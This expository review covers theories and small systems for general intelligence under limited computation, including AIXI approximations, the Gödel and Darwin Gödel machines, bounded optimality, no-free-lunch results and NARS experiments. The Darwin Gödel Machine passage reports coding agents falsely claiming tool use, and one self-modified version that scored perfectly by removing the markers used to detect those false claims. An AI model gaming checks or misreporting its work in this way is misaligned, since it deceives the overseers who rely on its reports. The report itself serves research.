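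AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching other agents. Kim and Lee describe an environment with short episodes that end in a reward. An agent that takes action 1 at every step gets a reward of 1, and one that starts with any other action gets a guaranteed reward of, say, 0.3. Suppose AIQI learns from the history of an agent that starts with action 1 but completes the sequence only 15% of the time. AIQI concludes that starting with action 1 is worth 0.15 and chooses the guaranteed 0.3. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that completing the sequence earns 1. AIXI can learn to act optimally from another agent's history whenever any agent can.

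Kim and Lee also tested a runnable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, repeating each experiment eight times. AIQI-CTW did better in all three for the same running time, because it makes each decision without sampling possible futures.

The comparison favours AIQI-CTW because Kim and Lee reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's resources to keep the running time manageable. MC-AIXI-CTW got 10,000 cycles in each game and 200 sampled futures per move, or 40 on the grid. In the original experiments, it needed 25,000 cycles and 500 samples to do well on the grid, and 5 million cycles in poker. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can reach optimal performance with far more computation, so their result is about which agent does better when computation is limited.

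The theorem also does not cover AIQI-CTW, the agent tested in the experiment. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires at least 10,000 levels of return, at least 1,307 predictors and a random action no more than once in 10,000 cycles. AIQI-CTW used between 9 and 13 levels, at most 12 predictors and a random action at least once in 100 cycles. It also uses context trees, whereas the theorem assumes a predictor with a grain of truth. As with MC-AIXI-CTW, the design was inspired by the ideal agent, but only the experiment shows that it works.

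### From proofs to benchmark tests

AIXI*tl* requires proofs about the programs it runs but never changes its own procedure, which is why it loses Soares's games. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its own hardware, software and goal. While it works on its task, it searches for a proof that a specific change to its code would lead to more expected reward than leaving the code alone, and it makes the change only if it finds one.

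If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search for a better change. A proof that a change is worth making now therefore also proves that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile. In that sense every change is optimal, provided the axioms are true. But the machine can't make an improvement without such a proof, and for most useful changes to a complicated program, nobody knows how to write one.

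Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system modifies coding agents, each made up of a large language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agents edit this code, while the model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, lets it examine its own failures and write a modified version of itself, and tests the new version on a benchmark of programming tasks. It keeps working versions in the archive even if they are not the best, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later.

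Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compares several attempted solutions. But a change can raise a score without fixing the intended problem. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agent from claiming to have used tools that it hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims.

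Zhang and colleagues used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the set. That benchmark has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Prior exposure is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the first and last agents used the same language model. But the Darwin Gödel Machine has only test results to justify its changes, whereas a Gödel machine's proof would remain valid even if a benchmark turned out to be flawed.

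### Compressing one puzzle at a time

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) applied the idea of the shortest description to individual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

An approach in the spirit of Solomonoff would search for the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, then read the missing grid from its output. Nobody can search all programs, so Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, fixes most of the program in advance. This fixed part runs a small neural network that turns random numbers into grids. The program's length then depends mainly on how many bits it takes to specify the numbers and correct the network's mistakes. Program length in general doesn't change smoothly, but an estimate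 of this bit count does as the network changes, so the standard training method for neural networks can reduce it. The network only has to reproduce the grids that are given, and the answer is whatever it prints for the missing grid once the program is short.

CompressARC trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle, whereas other researchers train large networks in advance to act as universal predictors. Its network has about 76,000 adjustable numbers and takes roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. CompressARC solved 34.75% of the puzzles in the benchmark's public training set and 20% of those in the harder public evaluation set.

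Those scores are now far below the best. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this large language model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the version of the benchmark that Liao and Gu used, though on different puzzles. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of short descriptions, because language models learn from a vast amount of data before they see a puzzle, while CompressARC has no prior training.

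CompressARC does have some built-in knowledge. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike at first. This gives some rules short descriptions and others long ones, just as the choice of universal machine does for AIXI. But with CompressARC, researchers can measure the effect by removing one of these symmetries and counting how many puzzles the system still solves.

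## What does it mean to do well with limited computation?

AIXI's definition of the best agent doesn't account for how long an agent takes to choose an action. MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW run on ordinary computers, but their designers can't use that definition to judge whether these agents use the hardware well. Some researchers have therefore proposed definitions that account for the computation an agent uses, or that average over the worlds that matter instead of all computable worlds.

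### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) object to perfect rationality, the traditional ideal in economics and decision theory. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. No real agent can do this in an interesting environment, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. AI researchers often settled for programs that eventually find the action that was best when the computation began. Such a chess program picks the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

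Russell and Subramanian instead look for the best program. Let *M* be a machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average value of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l\in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

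Perfect rationality uses a similar formula but maximises over every possible rule for choosing actions, including rules that no program on *M* could follow in time. A machine can always meet the bounded standard, because one of the programs that fit on it must be at least as good as the rest. The standard needs no separate penalty for slowness, because the environment keeps changing while a program computes. AIXI*tl* would still be checking proofs when the game ended, so it would be worth no more than a program that does nothing.

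Suppose a slow program finds a move worth 10 in 8 seconds, a quick one finds a move worth 7 in 1 second, and a program that misses the deadline earns nothing.

| Situation | Slow program | Quick program |
|---|---|---|
| 5-second deadline | 0 | 7 |
| 5-second deadline, machine twice as fast | 10 | 7 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.25 | 8 | 6.75 |

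With a 5-second deadline, the quick program is optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the slow program finishes in 4 seconds and becomes optimal, although the game is the same. The optimal program therefore depends on the machine. AIXI also depends on a machine, but anyone can check the speed and memory of a real computer.

Bounded optimality leaves some of AIXI's problems with being part of the world unsolved. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, so the framework can't represent Soares's game, in which Omega reads Rob's memory before deciding whether to trade.

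### A mail sorter that doesn't know its deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with a machine that sorts letters. It scans the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, at a random time. The machine can run several neural networks one after another. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the current letter if none has.

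An uncertain deadline can make it worthwhile to run more than one program, because a quick program's answer can be used if a slower one doesn't finish in time. In the game above, suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The quick program alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the slow one alone has 0.2 × 10 = 2. Running the quick program and then the slow one gives answers after 1 and 9 seconds, for an expected value of 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.6.

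Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 networks, which took between 1 and 40 seconds to run. They assumed that a network that runs for *t* seconds reads the address correctly with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−0.9*t*</sup>, or 59% after 1 second and 93% after 3. They scored the sorter on its accuracy, its speed and how many letters it rejected. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both did best at about six letters per minute, and at that rate the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. When they made individual arrivals less predictable but kept the average arrival time fixed, the single network did worse, while the sequence did about as well as before.

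The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so we can infer little from it about real post offices. But unlike AIXI, the example can be tested. Anyone can run the simulation, and if a program beat the supposedly optimal sequence under the same conditions, the proof or the code would have to contain a mistake.

### Finding the best program

A designer still has to find the optimal program, which may be too hard in some cases but isn't for the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one optimal sequence runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy, so the designer only has to decide which networks to include. With 40 networks, that leaves 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possibilities. A technique called dynamic programming avoids checking them all by building the best long sequences out of the best short ones. The number of steps is proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>*L*,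 where *n* is the number of networks and *L* is their total running time. For the simulated sorter, that is 40<sup>2</sup> × 820, or about 1.3 million steps.

The number of steps grows if the designer measures time more finely, because *L* is a thousand times as large in milliseconds as in seconds. An approximate version of the method avoids this problem. Russell and Subramanian had no proof that finding the exact optimum is intractable, but they cite a related result by John Binder. If a method can learn about the deadline only by querying the probability that the deadline has passed by particular times, it may need exponentially many queries in the worst case.

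The sorter's designer chooses from 40 finished parts, but a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them is the best possible chess program for that computer under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which. Bounded optimality therefore requires only what the agent's computer can do, but finding the best program may be impossible for the designer. The definition ignores the effort of the designer's search. That is reasonable for a sorter that will run for years, but less so for an agent that has to redesign itself while it runs.

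The networks don't have to be perfect. Russell and Subramanian prove that if a learning method produces networks that are each within ε of the best possible for their running time, and estimates their accuracy to within ε<sub>*q*</sub>, then with high probability the resulting sequence is at most ε + 2ε<sub>*q*</sub> worse than the optimal one. With ε = 0.02 and ε<sub>*q*</sub> = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. However, this learning all happens before the sorter starts work. An agent that learns while it works may have no stable best program if its memory is too small, and may have to keep rewriting itself as parts of its program become obsolete. Russell and Subramanian leave open this case, which matters most for general intelligence.

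### Good enough on a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be too demanding for most interesting agents, so they also defined a weaker version. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every other program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*<sub>0</sub>,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

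*V*\* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast as *M*. The program may waste time, as long as a fixed increase in speed always makes up for it. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they ignore constant factors in comparing the running times of sorting methods.

In the game, the slow program passes a simple version of this test for a 5-second deadline because it earns 10 on a machine twice as fast. The quick program fails for a 10-second deadline because it finds a move worth 7 however fast the machine is, while the slow program earns 10 on the original machine.

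A single program can pass the test for every deadline. The designer finds the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the machine runs them in that order until the real deadline arrives. If the real deadline is *d* seconds, the first program designed for at least that long takes less than 2*d*. Running it and all the earlier programs takes less than 4*d*, so a machine four times as fast will finish in time. The designer doesn't need to know the deadline, as long as the machine gets a signal when it arrives.

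A factor of four is small, but the definition allows any constant, so a program that needs a machine a trillion times as fast would also qualify. Russell and Subramanian accept that the result would be much less welcome if *k* were enormous.

### Weighting environments and goals by relevance

Bounded optimality does not specify which environments belong in **E** or how likely each one is. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on the theory and engineering of AGI for decades, deals with this choice directly. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π as

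$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} w(\mu,g,T)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}, \qquad w(\mu,g,T) = \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\nu(\mu)$$

Here *w* is the combined weight of an environment μ, a goal *g* and a period *T*, and *V* is how well the agent can be expected to achieve the goal during that period. The factor ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, and γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the length of *T* is suitable for judging the goal and 0 if it isn't. For example, one second of play is too short to judge a chess player, so τ would be 0.

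The Legg-Hutter score has the same structure, but its weights come from program length and its rewards are part of the environment. Different weights can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with two environments, the generalist beat the specialist, but swapping the two weights puts the specialist ahead by 0.84 to 0.53.

Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence also counts resources:

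$$\Pi_{\mathit{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} w(\mu,g,T)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}\,\sum_{Q}\frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}$$

*Q* is an amount of computation, combining time, memory and energy in one number, and η(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. Dividing by *Q* gives a higher score to an agent that achieves the same result with less computation.

This measure can rank programs very differently from bounded optimality. If *Q* is measured in seconds, the slow program scores 10/8 = 1.25 and the quick one 7/1 = 7. The quick program therefore ranks higher even if both have a full minute and nobody has another use for the time. A program that finds a move worth 1 in a hundredth of a second scores 100 and beats them both. Goertzel also suggests treating computation as a separate objective and looking for agents that no other agent beats on every objective. This stops the fastest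 program from winning outright, but it doesn't rule out any of the three, so somebody still has to decide how much a better move is worth.

Goertzel measures the breadth of an agent's intelligence separately, by how evenly its efficiency is spread across contexts. An agent that is equally efficient in eight equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that achieves something in only one context has a breadth of 0. Breadth alone does not measure ability, because an agent that is equally inefficient in all eight contexts also has a breadth of 3 bits.

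### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in 1996, show that no learning method is better than any other on average if all problems are equally likely. Someone who doesn't know which problems matter therefore can't find a better method by treating them all as equally likely.

In a small example, a learner has seen 0101 and must predict the next two bits, which are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the learner guesses 01, it gets both bits right in one case, one bit right in two cases and neither in the last, so it averages one bit out of two. Every other guess has the same average. Having seen 0101 doesn't help the learner, because the four continuations would be equally likely after any other beginning.

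Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, does not claim that real problems are like this. He uses the uniform average as a tool for studying what a method's success depends on. If *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, the probability that a method *A* reaches performance φ after *m* observations is

$$P(\phi\mid A,m)=\sum_f P(f)\,P(\phi\mid f,A,m)$$

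*P*(*f*) describes the world and the other factor describes the method. A method does well if it suits the problems that are likely to come up, but any method that does well on one set of problems does correspondingly badly on others.

Wolpert applies this to cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several learning methods on data held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Another scientist might keep the one with the most errors. Averaged over all problems, the two do equally well on new data. Wolpert grants that it is hard to construct problems on which the second scientist wins, and that nobody would choose to work that way. But he points out that no one has formally stated what the world must be like for cross-validation to be the better choice.

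Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that when all problems in a finite set are equally likely, methods tie exactly only if shuffling the values of any problem gives another problem in the set. For example, suppose a program is looking for the lowest point on a map. Shuffling the heights of a smooth landscape usually makes it jagged, so a set that contains only smooth landscapes does not meet the condition. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

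Non-uniformity implies that some methods probably do better than others on real problems, but it does not show which ones. Wolpert therefore does not accept it alone as an answer to his theorems. He makes the same objection to the claim that universal induction escapes them. Solomonoff's method does well on average if short programs are more likely to describe the world, but this is an assumption about *P*(*f*) like any other.

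### Real data are far from random

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) defends this assumption with evidence about real data. At most one random string in about 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if the labels in a large enough data set are random, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing. An average over all possible data sets therefore consists almost entirely of cases with nothing to learn.

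Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several real image and tabular data sets. If a network predicts most labels well, a file that contains the network and a list of corrections can be much shorter than the list of labels.

They also tested whether a learner has to be designed for its subject. They took tables of data from unrelated fields, including airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each column. Then they used the images to train a small network designed for image recognition. It performed well, even though the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained network could be compressed explained most of this success. They also found that the language model GPT-2 produces simple sequences more often than complicated ones even before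 training.

These results support the view that a single method can learn many things people want to learn. They are weaker evidence for averaging over all computable worlds, because people choose which data to collect and rarely keep data in which they can find no pattern. In any case, a preference for short programs is not enough for an agent that acts, as the dogmatic prior showed.

A short description can also be slow to use. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input, so there are many short algorithms they cannot carry out. A learner with limited computation may need a world whose patterns are quick to compute as well as simple to describe.

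Goldblum and colleagues are more optimistic about cross-validation than Wolpert. They calculate that a researcher could use 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models and, with a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. Wolpert objects to how people interpret such guarantees. The guarantees fix the true pattern and average over data sets that might have turned up, whereas a researcher has one data set and doesn't know the pattern. Both can be right, because the calculation shows that the held-back examples are unlikely to be misleading by chance, provided that new examples come from the same source, while Wolpert's theorems are about what the data already in hand can justify.

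### Which worlds should count?

In their report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI meant to be useful in our own. Excluding some worlds would require strong assumptions, which a designer might make without noticing. They suggest that the remedy may be to train a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. The data would then determine how much weight each world gets, so nobody would have to specify the weights by hand. This is practical, but it makes the weights hard to inspect, and whoever chooses the sources still influences them.

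In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't remember and search enough positions. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

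LeCun and colleagues responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that people, with real limits on memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, so what a brain could learn without those limits is irrelevant. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays poorly by computer standards.

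Russell and Subramanian distinguish between what a machine can compute eventually and what it can compute in time. This resolves much of the disagreement, because Hassabis's claim is about the former and LeCun's is about the latter, so they could both be true. Bounded optimality also suggests that it would be fairer to compare Carlsen with the best chess program a human brain could run under tournament rules, though nobody knows how well that program would play.

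Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence "not feasible", and cite the no-free-lunch theorems against definitions that cover everything computable. The theorems don't support this objection, because they give every problem equal weight, while the Legg-Hutter score gives simpler environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. That would follow if every task needed its own share, but the image network that learned from tables suggests that one method can serve many tasks. Legg's proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence is a better reason to think that no real agent can do well everywhere. However, an agent doesn't have to do well everywhere to get a Legg-Hutter score.

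They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Researchers can time this, whereas nobody can compute a Legg-Hutter score. But if one system learns languages faster and another learns surgery faster, the comparison depends on how important each task is, so somebody still has to choose weights like Goertzel's.

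## Which small learning systems have been built, and what did they show?

Russell and Subramanian left open the case of an agent that must learn while it works and has too little memory to store everything it encounters. Three research programmes start from limits like these. Pei Wang designs reasoning systems on the assumption that they never have enough knowledge or time. Supporters of the big world hypothesis study agents that can never stop learning because the world is always larger than they are. Michael Timothy Bennett asks which hypothesis a limited learner should prefer, and rejects the universal theorists' preference for the shortest one.

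### Intelligence as adaptation to scarcity

Wang, a computer scientist, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) summarises the requirements for such a system as working in real time, accepting new input at any moment, and having a constant processing ability and a constant amount of storage. AIXI does not meet the processing and storage requirements because it needs unlimited amounts of both.

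Faster computers would not answer this objection to AIXI. On Wang's definition, a system needs intelligence because it can't consider every possibility before it acts. AIXI can consider every possibility, so it never faces the problem that intelligence is supposed to solve.

A defender of AIXI could repeat the chess argument and say that a theorist can add the limits later, but Wang's definition implies that a theory without them omits what it is supposed to explain. A definition can't settle this disagreement, but a working system built on Wang's assumption would be evidence for his view.

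His attempt at one is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system treats no statement about the world as certain, so it can revise any belief when it gets new evidence. Several programs implement the theory, and most of the experiments below use one called OpenNARS for Applications (ONA). Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse wrote ONA to overcome the limitations of an earlier program, OpenNARS.

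### How NARS counts evidence

NARS attaches two numbers to each statement. If *w*<sup>+</sup> is the amount of evidence for the statement and *w* is the total evidence for and against it, then

$$f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+k}$$

The frequency *f* is the share of the evidence that is positive. The confidence *c* measures how much evidence there is, and *k* is a constant, usually 1.

Suppose ONA has pressed a button four times just after a light came on, and a door opened three of those times. ONA then gives the statement "pressing the button when the light is on opens the door" a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If the door stays shut on the fifth press, it has opened on 3 of 5 presses, so the frequency falls to 0.6 and the confidence rises to 0.83. After 75 openings in 100 presses, the same failure would lower the frequency only from 0.75 to 0.743. Beliefs with more evidence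 therefore change less, and the designer doesn't have to choose how fast the system learns.

Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how ONA combines the two numbers when it has to choose an action. It calculates the statement's "expectation":

$$e = c\left(f-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12$$

For the door, the expectation is 0.7 before the failure and 0.58 after it. An action that has worked once in one attempt has an expectation of 0.75, while one that has worked 90 times in 100 has about 0.9. ONA therefore chooses the second action, even though the first has a higher frequency.

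Hammer counts it as an advantage that this requires no prior probability distribution. But with *k* = 1, the formula simplifies to (*w*<sup>+</sup> + ½)/(*w* + 1), which a Bayesian can derive from a particular prior over how often the door opens. MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI, uses the same formula to predict the next bit at the leaves of its context trees, so NARS gives the same answer when it only has to count successes and failures.

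The two approaches differ more in how they combine beliefs. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares NARS with probabilistic logic networks (PLN), which, unlike NARS, use prior probabilities. In one basic kind of inference, NARS gives the conclusion the same frequency as one of the premises, which is very different from the result of statistical reasoning. But the two systems often produce similar results when PLN's prior probabilities are highly uncertain.

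ONA also has to connect events that happen at different times. It multiplies the earlier event's confidence by a factor β for each step between them, so with β = 0.8, an event three steps back keeps about half of its confidence. When the light comes on, ONA immediately adds a little evidence against its prediction that the door will open. If the door then opens, ONA adds a larger amount of evidence for the prediction. ONA therefore doesn't need a rule for how long to wait before counting a prediction as a failure.

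### How ONA divides its time

Even a modest collection of beliefs allows more inferences than a machine has time to make. Hammer and Lofthouse's *‘OpenNARS for Applications’* describes how ONA chooses which inferences to make. ONA keeps inputs and conclusions in a queue of fixed size. In each cycle, it takes the items with the highest priority, combines them with related beliefs, and puts the results back into the queue. When the queue is full, each new item replaces the one with the lowest priority. A cycle takes about the same time however many beliefs ONA has stored, so it can always respond quickly, though not always with its best answer.

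New inputs start with a priority of 1, and priorities decay over time and with use. The priority of a conclusion is the product of four numbers: the priority of the event that triggered the inference, the priority of the belief involved, the conclusion's expectation, and 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of parts in the conclusion. If the first three are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, a conclusion with three parts has a priority of 0.28 and one with seven parts has a priority of 0.19. ONA therefore gives simpler conclusions higher priority, which affects which inferences it makes next. AIXI also favors simplicity, but it does so by assigning simpler hypotheses a higher probability.

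Long-term memory also has a fixed size. When it is full, ONA discards the least useful concept. It scores usefulness as the number of times it has used a concept, divided by one plus the number of cycles since the last use. A concept used 20 times, but not for 99 cycles, scores 20/100 = 0.2, while one used only once, in the current cycle, scores 1. ONA would discard the older concept first and have to learn it again if it became relevant.

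To pursue a goal, ONA looks for actions it predicts will achieve the goal. It takes the most promising action if its expectation is high enough, and otherwise sets the conditions for those actions as new goals. At first it has no such predictions, so it tries actions at random, and does this less as its predictions improve.

In one of Hammer and Lofthouse's tests, ONA had to find a way to unscrew a screw without a screwdriver, using facts about various objects. It consistently worked out within 30 inference steps that it could melt and reshape a toothbrush, while OpenNARS often needed 100,000 steps or more. In a 24-hour test on the video game Pong, ONA hit the ball about 157 times for every miss, compared with 2.5 times for OpenNARS, even though ONA's ball moved about twice as fast. These results show progress within NARS, but a comparison with a different kind of learner is more informative.

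### ONA against Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method from 1989. It keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the estimated future reward from the new situation. The designer chooses the learning rate α, which determines how far the estimate moves.

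Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning in Space Invaders, Pong and a grid world with a robot. The two systems did about equally well when the current situation and action were enough to predict what comes next. ONA did better when they weren't enough, which is less surprising because a Q-learning table has no entries for earlier events.

*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnusson, 2023) extended the comparison to seven tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. Each system ran ten times per task for 100,000 steps.

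| Task | Reward for the Q-learner | Better learner |
|---|---|---|
| Walk along a cliff to a goal | −1 per step, −100 for stepping off the cliff | Q-learning |
| Drive a taxi passenger to a destination | −1 per step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, 20 for a delivery | Q-learning |
| Flappy Bird | 1 for each step the bird survives, plus a point for each pipe it passes | Q-learning |
| Cross a frozen lake, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 | 1 for reaching the goal | ONA |
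| Cross a slippery frozen lake, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 | 1 for reaching the goal | ONA |

Beikmohammadi and Magnusson conclude that ONA and Q-learning perform comparably on average and that NARS is promising, especially when chance is involved. But the two systems didn't get the same information. ONA received a signal only when it completed a task. The Q-learner also got a reward only at the goal on the frozen lakes, but in the other three tasks it received feedback at every step. For example, it lost 100 points for stepping off the cliff, while ONA received no such penalty. Q-learning outperformed ONA in exactly the tasks in which its reward contained more information than ONA's signal.

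The slippery lakes are the best evidence for ONA. An agent there moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. ONA solved both lakes, while Q-learning did not reliably solve either. *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (Beikmohammadi, 2022), an earlier version of the comparison, had the same winners, with one run per task and a learning rate of 0.7. At this rate, the last three updates determine 97% of each value in the Q-learner's table. On a slippery lake, the Q-learner therefore responds mostly to recent luck, whereas ONA's counts average over all its experience.

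Beikmohammadi and Magnusson acknowledge that different settings might help Q-learning, but argue that a test of generality should avoid settings that change over time because these are specific to an environment. This is a fair point in favour of counting evidence, but a lower fixed learning rate would not break their rule. The result shows that ONA needs less tuning, but not whether it would beat a Q-learner tuned for noise.

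### When the controls change

A system that adapts should also cope when the environment changes. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) tested ONA and four reinforcement learners on a task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far. Once a learner had averaged at least 195 time steps per attempt over 100 attempts, the researchers reversed the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right. After the learner succeeded again, they restored the original controls.

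All five learners performed much worse when the controls were reversed. Eberding and colleagues report that only ONA performed about as well in the last phase as in the first, which they interpret as evidence that it had retained its earlier knowledge. But they also say that the Q-learner and its neural network version reached the success condition faster after every change. So those two were also adapting, though perhaps by relearning quickly rather than remembering.

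The experiment is too small to rank the learners. ONA had five runs, while most of the others had 30. Eberding and colleagues justify this by saying that ONA behaves deterministically. For ONA, they also divided the cart's position, its speed, and the pole's angle and rotation into four ranges each, giving 256 combinations, with narrow ranges near the balanced position. The Q-learner had 2,592 combinations with evenly sized ranges. Choosing the ranges gives a learner some of its designer's knowledge, as they point out for the Q-learner, and this is also true for ONA.

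The evidence formula may also make ONA slow to adapt to change. If a prediction has succeeded 100 times and the controls are then reversed, it has to fail 100 times before its frequency falls to one half. This stability is useful on a slippery lake, where the rules stay the same. ONA's limited memory and random actions may help it recover after a change, but the frequency formula alone does not.

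### NARS outside small tasks

Researchers have also used OpenNARS outside games to identify jaywalking pedestrians in street-camera footage, with a separate program detecting and tracking the people. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* also applies OpenNARS to real-time visual reasoning. These applications show that NARS's reasoning can be useful in practice, but they don't test whether NARS could learn visual perception on its own.

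*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems from ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and gives ONA 20 cycles to work on each. The benchmark includes only translations that its authors had already checked by running them in ONA, so it is better suited to testing translation into Narsese than to measuring how often ONA fails on ordinary problems. According to *DriftScript* (2026), few non-specialists can read or write Narsese easily.

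The main weakness of NARS is how it selects inferences, which matters because it can't consider them all. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) calls Wang's method "very naive" because it has difficulty eliminating useless inferences and reaching significant results in time. The paper suggests using reinforcement learning to train the selection. If that turned out to be necessary, NARS would handle limited resources by using one of the methods it is supposed to replace.

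The logic also has unresolved problems. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't specify how to reason about avoiding an event, such as falling off a cliff. The usual approach of treating the opposite of the event as a goal leads to a paradox in a simple example. The paper also questions whether the formulas OpenNARS and ONA use to calculate how desirable a goal is are well justified.

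### Why learning might never end

NARS has fixed limits because its designers build them in. According to the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in 2024, every agent has limits because the world is always bigger than the agent. If the best fixed policy is too complicated for an agent to store, the agent should keep adjusting a simpler one to its current surroundings. Researchers call this tracking.

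For example, suppose a learner can store only one number, which it uses to predict tomorrow's temperature. The temperature is 10 degrees for half the year and 20 degrees for the other half. The best fixed prediction is 15, with a squared error of 25 every day. A learner that always predicts that tomorrow will be the same as today is wrong only twice a year, by 10 degrees, so its average squared error is about 0.5. A learner with enough memory for a calendar could learn this fixed pattern and then stop learning, but a learner that can store only one number does better if it keeps updating that number.

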